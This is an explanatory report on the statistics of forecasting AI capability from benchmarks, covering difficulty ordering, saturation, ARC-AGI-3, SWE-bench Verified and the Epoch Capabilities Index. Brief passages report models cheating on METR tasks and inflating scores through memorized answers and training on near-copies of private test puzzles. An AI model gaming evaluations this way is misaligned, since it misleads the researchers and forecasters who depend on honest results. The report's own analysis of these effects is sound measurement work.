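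The three features the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect ran in the wrong direction. Among the other features, only the one for tasks solvable by known methods reached statistical significance, and it did so barely, on just one of three measures.

Such features may still matter. They may vary too little within METR's suite to show an effect, because most of its tasks are software tasks. The rough estimates of human times could also hide an effect, as could the rule that a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly. The researcher suspects that models do better on tasks close to their training data and on tasks where they can improve a solution step by step. But forecasters can't use the analysis to predict how much harder or easier an unsolved task will be for AI than its length suggests.

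### Learning the order from weaker models

Items could still have the same order of difficulty across AI models, even though that order differs from the human one. If so, researchers could learn the order from current models and apply it to future ones.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested something close to this. They studied ways to save money by running a new model on a few items and estimating its full score. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with item-by-item results for at least 84 models on each. Each method used complete results for one group of models. For every other model, it estimated the full benchmark score from at most 50 items.

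The simplest method reports a model's average score on 50 random items. This is easy to beat, because the estimate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points for a model whose true score is 80%. The other methods also use patterns in the known models' answers. Two of them estimate item difficulty with item response theory.

When the known and new models came from the same mix, the patterns helped every method beat the plain average on more than half of the benchmarks. A basic regression, which learns how success on the 50 sampled items relates to the full score, cut the average error by 37%.

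Zhang and colleagues then used the weaker models as the known group and the strongest as the new one, as happens when a company releases a better model. In this test, none of the existing methods still beat the plain average consistently. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the regression more than halved the error when the known models covered the full range of scores. When it was fitted only to models scoring below 80%, its predictions became much worse for models scoring well above that level.

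One method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, did consistently beat the plain average. Adapted for the study from other areas of statistics, it uses the sampled items to correct for errors in the learned pattern. The gains were modest, though, and shrank as the performance gap between the new models and the weaker, known ones grew.

There are two possible reasons for the failure. Strong models may find items hard in a different order from weak ones, or the order may be the same but the weak models' results contain too little information about the hardest items. For example, if 20 items separate the better weak models from the worse ones, every strong model may solve all 20, and the items that separate strong models may be ones that every weak model failed. The study doesn't show which reason matters more, but errors were larger for models whose answers were less similar to those of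 the known models.

Either way, item patterns from past models are least reliable for the models a forecaster cares about. The forecaster also has less data than the methods in this study, which used 50 answers from each new model.

### Rating items on general scales

Researchers can also rate the items directly instead of inferring difficulty from the models' results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for the demands an item can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding what other people believe. Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks.

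A single difficulty percentile would hide differences in the abilities that items require. In a classic psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. This item may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning, while a hard arithmetic problem could have the opposite ratings.

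The rubrics also cover features that make an item harder without requiring deeper skill, such as the amount of work involved. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. An item made of ten additions could therefore share a percentile with a problem that needs insight, and a model that became slightly more careful would improve only on the additions.

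Rating items on 18 scales instead of one explains why models trade places in the rankings. A model that is strong in logic and weak in factual knowledge will do badly on different items than a model with the opposite profile. A rating of 4 for logical reasoning also means the same thing in every benchmark, unlike a percentile.

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings on 15 language models. For each model, they trained a predictor to estimate the model's chance of success on an item from the item's ratings. These predictors were more accurate on individual items than methods that use the item's text, and their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not in their training data.

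This is a good way to compare items across benchmarks, but it only partly solves the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. The predictor needs a model's results on the rated items before it can predict anything about that model, and a future model has no results yet. A forecaster would first have to extrapolate models' levels on the 18 abilities, and moving from level 3 to level 4 on a rubric may not take as much progress as moving from 4 to 5.

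### Refitting difficulty with a model left out

There is also evidence that a single order of difficulty can be quite stable. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 problems built at Meta, most of which combine several kinds of reasoning with everyday knowledge. In one problem, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code on its letterhead and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The meeting probably never took place, because ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963.

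Patel and colleagues estimated difficulty and capability together, using a version of the item curve that allows partial credit. Their leaderboard has 47 entries, each a model at a particular setting, such as how long it may think before answering. To check the result, they removed one entry at a time, refitted the item difficulties using the other 46, and re-estimated the removed entry's capability from the new difficulties. The capability estimates changed by a median of 0.024 log-odds units and never by more than 0.063, while the whole leaderboard spans about 3 units.

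So the difficulties hardly depend on whether any one entry is in the sample. But this check is much less demanding than the one by Zhang and colleagues, who held back all the strongest models at once. The 47 entries come from only 22 models, so removing one entry often leaves the same model in the data at another setting.

The order of difficulty also shifts a little with the setting. When models moved from a low to a medium thinking budget, their capability rose an average of 0.42 units on spatial and intuitive problems but only 0.17 on constraint-following problems. Spatial problems therefore became easier relative to the others, though the items hadn't changed.

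The hardest items have fitted difficulties far above the ability of any model in the data. The 5th percentile item has a difficulty of about −3.3 and the 95th percentile item about +10.3, while the strongest model reached only about 1.6. The 95th percentile item is therefore 8.7 units above the best model, nearly three times the distance between the best and worst entries on the leaderboard. The 10.3 estimate comes from extrapolating the item's curve well past every model in the data. Any forecast of when AI will solve that item relies on this extrapolation, and removing one leaderboard entry at a time doesn't test it.

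## What happens to a forecast near the bottom or the top of the scale?

Benchmark scores are least useful to a forecaster when they are close to 0% or 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models are so close to its ceiling (the highest score attainable in practice) that their scores no longer distinguish them. Models at 98% and 99% may differ greatly in capability or hardly at all. The same problem occurs at the floor, where a model that can almost solve the items and one that is nowhere near solving them both score about zero.

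### How much a score reveals about capability

The loss is easy to calculate for a benchmark of n items that all have the same difficulty b and a discrimination of 1. The model then has the same chance of success on every item. Its score S estimates that chance, and turning the item curve around gives its capability:

θ = b + ln(S / (1 − S))

The standard error of S is √(S(1 − S)/n), as before. A small error in S produces an error in θ that is 1/(S(1 − S)) times as large, because that is the slope of the logarithm. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of capability:

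SE(θ) = 1 / √(nS(1 − S))

For a benchmark of 500 items, the formulas give these values:

| Score | Standard error of the score (points) | Standard error of capability (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 80% or 20% | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| 90% or 10% | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 98% or 2% | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 99.8% or 0.2% | 0.2 | 1.00 |

The error bars on a chart of scores shrink toward the top, so the results look more precise there, but the uncertainty about capability more than triples as the score rises from 50% to 98%. A benchmark would need about 6,400 items to measure the capability of a model scoring 98% as precisely as 500 items measure that of a model scoring 50%.

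This uncertainty can also be expressed as months of progress. On the middle band of SWE-bench Verified, the log-odds of success rose by about 0.24 a month from mid-2025. At that pace, the 95% confidence interval extends about three weeks in either direction for a model scoring 50%, and more than two and a half months in either direction for a model scoring 98%.

At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the formula cannot give a finite estimate of capability. If a model solves all 500 items, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.6% of the time. That puts its capability at least 5.1 units above the items' difficulty, with no upper limit. A score of zero gives only an upper limit. A forecaster who treats a perfect score as a measurement instead of a lower limit will conclude that progress has stopped.

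A given score provides the most information about a model's capability when all items are equally difficult. Each item adds P(1 − P) to that information, where P is the model's chance of solving it, so items the model is certain to solve or certain to fail add nothing. If a score of 98% comes from 490 trivial items and 10 impossible ones, the model could become far more capable without its score changing.

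Multiple-choice tests measure capability even less precisely near the bottom of the scale. With four options, guessing alone scores 25% on average, and chance obscures small differences just above that level. A score of 27% on 500 such items gives a capability estimate with a standard error of about 1.0, three times that for a 2% score on a benchmark without guessing.

### Why early scores can't locate the ceiling

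A forecaster watching a new benchmark has only low scores to work with. The usual logistic S-curve has three unknowns, which are its ceiling L, its growth rate k and its midpoint t₀:

S(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost exactly the exponential L × exp(k(t − t₀)). Doubling L and moving the midpoint later by ln(2)/k leaves this early part unchanged, so early scores can't determine L and the midpoint separately.

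A forecaster would notice little difference early on between the two curves below, 100/(1 + 4 exp(−t)) and 50/(1 + 1.5 exp(−1.127t)), where t is in years.

| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| −2 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| −1 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 49.2% |

For scores up to 20%, the two columns differ by at most half a point, which is less than the sampling error alone, about 1.2 points for a score of 8% on 500 items. Four years later, the columns differ by 44 points.

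The ceiling starts to show only when growth visibly slows, which on a logistic curve happens around half of the final level. By then, much of what the forecaster wanted to predict has already happened. Even a long series may not show the ceiling clearly enough. On GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks with 10 and 9 frontier points, Krakauer found that a straight line, which has no ceiling, did better than either S-curve.

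Many forecasters avoid estimating the ceiling by assuming it is 100%. This assumption fails if some items are faulty or have no agreed right answer.

### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most from developers' own model reports. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems reachable. They call it stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, since a better kind of model could still score clearly higher.

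Their saturation index starts from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. They divide this gap by its standard error to get a ratio R, and then compute:

Index = exp(−R²)

Five identical scores give an index of 1, and the index falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error as though a benchmark with n items had only √n, so 500 items count as about 22.

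That adjustment can change the index a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 500 items and the fifth best scores 92%. With the adjustment, the standard error of the gap is 7.4 points and the index is 0.85, which is high. With the full count of 500 items, the standard error is 1.6 points and the index is 0.02, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues found that using the full item count barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% of them in the same category.

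By their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 in the very high category. "Nearly half" is therefore fair under one reasonable definition of saturation, but a stricter definition could give a very different share. The comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated, though the trend wasn't statistically significant: 54.5% of those over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index when more items reduce the standard error. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.

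Other design choices that people expect to delay saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test items private showed no clear benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule one out.

Keeping test questions private might not be enough. ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks whose official scores come from private puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) plausibly argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, train a model on the solutions and so cover the kinds of puzzles in the private set without seeing it. The foundation believes something like this happened to the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a puzzle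 in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's own mapping of numbers to colours, which the prompt had not given.

Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that had resisted saturation, but its first version saturated soon afterwards. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that five models from three companies, released in October and November 2026, all scored 98.5% on it. Those scores would give a value of exactly 1 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index.

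GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is better evidence of the value of expert work. Specialists reviewed each question, and experts from other fields tried to answer it. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, points out that GPQA dates from late 2023, before today's reasoning models, and took about two years to saturate. By contrast, many of the early tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, saturated before its release. METR's task suite, which is used to measure the time horizon, is also running out of hard tasks.

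Burnham doesn't regard saturation as a failure, because even a benchmark that saturates on release shows that AI can do its tasks. Such a benchmark is a good record of achievement, but a forecaster needs to know how far the models' abilities exceed those tasks, which a saturated benchmark can't measure.

A high index also doesn't prove that models have reached a true ceiling. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. The saturated mathematics benchmarks had near-perfect top scores, but most writing benchmarks were highly saturated even though their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that no model can reach 100% on a writing task because the prompt leaves out some of what makes an answer good, such as the reader's taste. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if current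 models were stuck at similar levels.

### Recovering differences from transcripts

When several models solve the same items, their scores no longer separate them, but how they solve those items might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other groups, tested this on past models. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and treated an item as saturated if the three best models from one half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict how well the next half-year's models would do on the remaining, harder items.

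The predictions could use only transcripts of correct solutions to the saturated items. A transcript is the full record of a model's work, including its reasoning and tool use. In the most successful method, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more capability. The researchers converted these judgements into capability estimates using older models whose capability they knew.

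Across 16 newer models and four subjects, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only saturated scores. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units of capability to 0.5. Three simpler methods, including measuring transcript length and having a judge grade one transcript at a time, did not reliably beat the baseline.

However, the baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, which assumes no progress. A forecaster would at least have extended the trend, but the study doesn't compare the transcripts with a trend forecast.

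The method worked best in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In mathematics and science, the improvement over the baseline wasn't statistically significant. In repeat tests on earlier periods, the method failed to beat the baseline in four out of ten cases in those two subjects.

The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first wave of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the judge underestimated these models' capability by 2 to 3 units, and its squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. The look of a solution no longer indicated a model's capability in the same way, and no one could have learned this from the older transcripts.

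This failure limits the method's use in forecasting. The method can extend the life of a saturated benchmark while new models resemble old ones, but extending a trend also works well then. The method is also less accurate when companies hide their models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning increased the error roughly threefold or more in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even with all reasoning hidden, though, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models that the researchers tried in coding.

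### ARC-AGI-3: from floor to ceiling in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the four frontier models listed scored between 0.10% (Grok 4.20) and 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6).

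These scores are tiny partly because of the scoring rule. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level, not 10%. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

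The table shows what this does to a model that performs identically in every five-level game.

| Levels completed | Actions compared with the human baseline | Share of levels completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | Twice as many | 20% | 1.7% |
| First two | Twice as many | 40% | 5% |
| First three | Twice as many | 60% | 10% |
| First four | Twice as many | 80% | 16.7% |
| All five | Twice as many | 100% | 25% |
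| All five | The same number | 100% | 100% |

A model could complete the first level of every game with about 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline and still score only 0.5%. The scoring rule usefully stops models from earning credit by trying everything. But it also puts much of the early progress in the bottom few percent of the scale, while the last stage, from inefficient success to human efficiency, takes up three-quarters of it.

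In one game in the foundation's own tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, a program that manages the model's inputs and memory. Researchers had tailored this harness to such games. In another game, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. Its unaided score was the same in both games, although it was close to solving the first and apparently far from solving the second.

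The saturation index also doesn't distinguish scores near the floor from scores near the ceiling. It is 0.98 when calculated from the highest and lowest of ARC-AGI-3's four launch scores, with 55 games in the test set. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the benchmark was stagnated, but the stagnation soon ended.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model on July 24. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's November results, quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, show GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

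In March, a forecaster had four scores near zero and no trend. By late July there were enough data to draw a line, but the forecast depended heavily on whether the line was drawn in percentage points or log-odds. The record rose by 29.7 percentage points between March and July, and the same rise over the next four months gives 60% in November. In log-odds, the record rose from −5.29 to −0.84, and repeating that rise gives 97%. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score of 70.3% was between the two forecasts, closer to the first. Its score on the adapted setup was above both.

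In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so that it can continue working. These are general features of OpenAI's service, not designed specifically for this benchmark. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, told The Decoder that such features are acceptable if every customer can use them and the settings and cost are reported.

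Each setup measures something worth knowing, but a forecaster needs to track their scores separately. GPT-6 Astra's September scores differ by 37 points between the two setups, more than the whole rise from March to July. Someone who put the July score of 30.2% and an adapted score of 99.9% in the same series would credit the new model with the whole gain, though part of it came from better memory management.

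GPT-6 Astra's results also show how a ceiling erases differences. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, raising effort above low clearly helps, and scores span 45 points. On the adapted setup, they span barely 3 points, and maximum effort does slightly worse than high. Likewise, of the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra beats the cheaper Sol by 15.4 points on the standard setup but by only 1.8 on the adapted one.

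The scoring rule also caps each game's score at 100%. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, using the adapted setup at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A later model that halved the number of actions again would score almost no higher.

A model that works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to solve games long before they could solve them efficiently. Credit on most levels therefore jumps from none to nearly full, which would help to explain why scores rose so fast. The ARC Prize results page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for nine models from between early October and mid-November 2026. Five score below 6% and four above 97%. The five low-scoring models do fairly well on ARC-AGI-2, with scores from 57.5% to 81.7%, but ARC-AGI-3 shows little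 of the difference between them.

### SWE-bench Verified: two faults that bend the trend

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests and contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so together they can distort the trend in either direction.

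In its audit of 138 problems, OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that were too narrow. One test, for the code-checking tool Pylint, required a function called get_annotation that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

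Faulty tests lower the ceiling, which changes every estimate of the rate of progress. If the roughly 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve, the ceiling would be 83.6%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, according to its SWE-bench Verified page, which implies a ceiling of at least 90%. The next table converts the slow rise in the best published score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, into log-odds, counting only the solvable problems.

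| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds at 74.9% | Log-odds at 80.9% | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.09 | 1.44 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 2.19 | 0.58 |
| 83.6% | 2.15 | 3.40 | 1.25 |

Progress looks slow if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%, but the same two scores imply progress more than three times as fast if it is 83.6%. At that lower ceiling, the models had already solved nearly all the solvable problems. A forecaster who didn't know that faulty tests had lowered the ceiling would have mistaken the benchmark's saturation for a slowdown in AI.

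To test for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying to elicit details that could come only from training. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all reproduced parts of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the task and the fix, including the line numbers. This proves the models were exposed to some problems but doesn't measure how many points that exposure added to their scores.

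The effect of memorized answers on a trend depends on how models' exposure to the problems changes over time. If every model has memorized the same share of answers, all the scores are too high but the direction of the trend is still correct. If each new model's training data contains more copies and discussions of the problems than the last one's, the trend is too steep.

Memorized answers can also raise scores above the false ceiling. A model that fixes 97% of the sound problems and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 81%. A successor with the same skill would score 89% if it passed half of the flawed problems from memory, and 97% if it passed all of them. The chart would show a plateau at 81% and then two gains of 8 points, although the models had become no better at fixing unfamiliar bugs. The actual scores followed a similar path in 2026, though real improvement could explain that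 too.

Epoch AI's series also has a break in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and now shows only the new version's results by default, but anyone who joins the old and new series will see a jump that month. Epoch AI also removes each project's later history and blocks network access so that models can't look up the fix during the test, but a model may still remember it.

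## Does combining many benchmarks into one index help?

An index that links easy benchmarks to hard ones can keep tracking progress after the easy ones saturate. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explained how to build one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Epoch AI uses the method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How the method links benchmarks

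The formula resembles the item curve, but with a whole benchmark in place of each item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m should get right. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. As in the item curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α_b, reflects how widely the items vary in difficulty. If the items are about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores climb quickly once models reach that difficulty.

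A program estimates all these values together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The program isn't given release dates, so a trend over time isn't built into the result.

In this invented example, only the middle model has taken both benchmarks:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
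|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| Strong | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0. The weak model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. The middle model scores 88% there, which has log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. Its 12% on the hard benchmark has log-odds of −2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. The strong model's 73% on the hard benchmark has log-odds of 1, so its capability is 5. The method therefore estimates that the weak and strong models' capabilities are 5 units apart, even though the two never took the same test. It also predicts that the strong model would score 99% on the easy benchmark and the weak one 2% on the hard one.

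The capability estimates depend heavily on the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.5, its difficulty would be 6 and the strong model's capability would be 8, doubling its lead over the middle model from 3 units to 6. Both versions fit the four scores in the table perfectly. Testing another model with a capability of 1 could help show which slope is right, since it would score about 5% on the hard benchmark with a slope of 1 and about 8% with a slope of 0.5. But on 100 items, that difference is well within sampling error.

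Real data include many more linking models, but the newest and hardest benchmarks have few good scores. The researchers think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, because most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the gaps between them stay the same. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 doesn't change the predictions either, as long as the slopes are divided by 10. The three models could therefore be at 0, 2 and 5 or at 100, 120 and 150. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, since that percentage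 depends on where zero is set, but a gap that is twice as large as another stays twice as large under any choice of zero and unit.

### What the researchers found

The data included 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

Frontier capability rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This yearly gain is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 points on the ECI's scale. Extending the line gave about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

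The researchers also tested this kind of forecast on past data. A straight line fitted to data up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's models. They deliberately chose a hard case, since the first reasoning models came out that month and every later frontier model in the data was a reasoning model.

The trend was fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. Across 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference. But including models from before 2023 lowered the slope to 0.42, so the estimate depends on where the series starts.

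The researchers also replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about equally well, explaining 86.8% of their variation compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The fit therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but this leaves the distances between models in doubt. Going from 80% to 90% takes twice as large an increase in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the S-curve, but the same increase on the straight line.

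Some evidence suggests that pooling benchmarks measures general ability better than using a single benchmark does. The researchers compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. A few benchmarks did better than the pooled estimates, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data. Both measures rise over time, so some agreement is expected.

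### The ECI in 2026

The frontier ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to an Epoch AI trend analysis that uses data up to September 1, 2026. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. The top model in the data, Claude Fable 5, was released in June and scored 162.5 points, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes more than five months to rise by the width of that interval.

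Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026. That score was near the top of the range implied by the September trend. The newsletter gives the previous record as GPT-6 Astra's 169, while other reports put that model at 166.

Epoch AI's description of the index doesn't mention this discrepancy, but it suggests a likely reason. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can change a model's ECI even if its own benchmark scores stay the same. Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-5.5 Pro, whose ECI was 159 in Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* (2026) and 161.7 in the September data.

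The worked example shows how this can happen, since a new estimate of a hard benchmark's slope changes the strongest model's score. The ECI's two fixed points don't prevent this, because the leading models now score far above the higher one, 150.

A difference of 3 points equals about 11 weeks of progress at the current trend. It also changes how large the latest advance appears. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 5 points, or about four months of progress, if Astra is at 169, and by 8 points, or about seven months, if Astra is at 166. Forecasters should therefore take the whole series from one version of the index. Otherwise, they could mistake a revision for progress, for example by comparing November's 174 with September's 162.5.

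### Do the errors cancel out?

Combining benchmarks doesn't automatically solve the y-axis problem, which is that equal distances on a chart may not mean equal progress. Each benchmark distorts progress in its own way, and these errors average out only to the extent that they are independent.

Suppose 38 benchmarks each measure a year's progress with an error whose standard deviation is 10 points. If the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 10/√38, or 1.6 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is √(100 × (0.3 + 0.7/38)), or 5.6 points. Averaging a thousand such benchmarks would reduce it only to 5.5 points.

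Errors in different benchmarks are probably correlated because benchmark makers choose similar items. They generally want tasks that are quick to run and easy to grade, and that current models fail. *Rosetta Stone* says that its own selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Removing benchmarks at random can't reveal this bias if the remaining ones share it.

Near-duplicate benchmarks also get too much weight. The method uses each benchmark's total score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

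Faulty items hold strong models below 100%, and guessing on four-option questions keeps weak models near 25%. A curve that runs from 0% to 100% will therefore tend to place strong and weak models too close together, though the fitted slopes may correct some of this. Memorized answers can have the opposite effect by raising the scores of newer models, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

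Benchmark makers also build harder tests as models improve. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this may bias the index towards straight lines. For example, if models suddenly improved beyond what all the existing tests can measure, the index couldn't show the full gain until someone built harder ones. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, a straight trend is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

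Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and not yet saturated. To limit cherry-picking by developers, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. It acknowledges that developers can still get scores that are too high by optimizing for particular benchmarks.

*Rosetta Stone* tested whether optimization for well-known benchmarks inflates the index. It compared 9 benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported with 10 that they hadn't. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, which is between two and three months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So there is little sign that the index is greatly inflated, though the test can't detect a bias that both groups share.

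### Different scores in different fields

A single index also hides differences between fields. The 6-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score (170) and its software engineering score (164) equals about five months of progress at the general trend's rate.

Epoch AI publishes field scores partly to show such differences. The scores use the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 170 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 170 would be expected to do. A higher score in mathematics than in programming doesn't mean that Astra is better at mathematics in any absolute sense. Field scores can also be noisy, because Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a field, compared with four for the general index.

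Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability. He called the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

*Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that one number is a simplification but finds that it predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. One exception was SWE-bench Verified, where Claude models did better than predicted. Another was GeoBench, which includes images; several Claude models did worse than predicted on it, and Gemini models did better.

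A single index is safest for forecasting when models keep improving in the same mix of skills. If developers shifted their effort from mathematics to software, the general ECI could stay on its old trend while the trends in both fields changed.

### Did progress at Anthropic really double?

In November 2026, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR used a similar index to estimate how much AI development there had sped up (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, applies the *Rosetta Stone* method to both internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's approach.

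METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at the historical rate, in one year.

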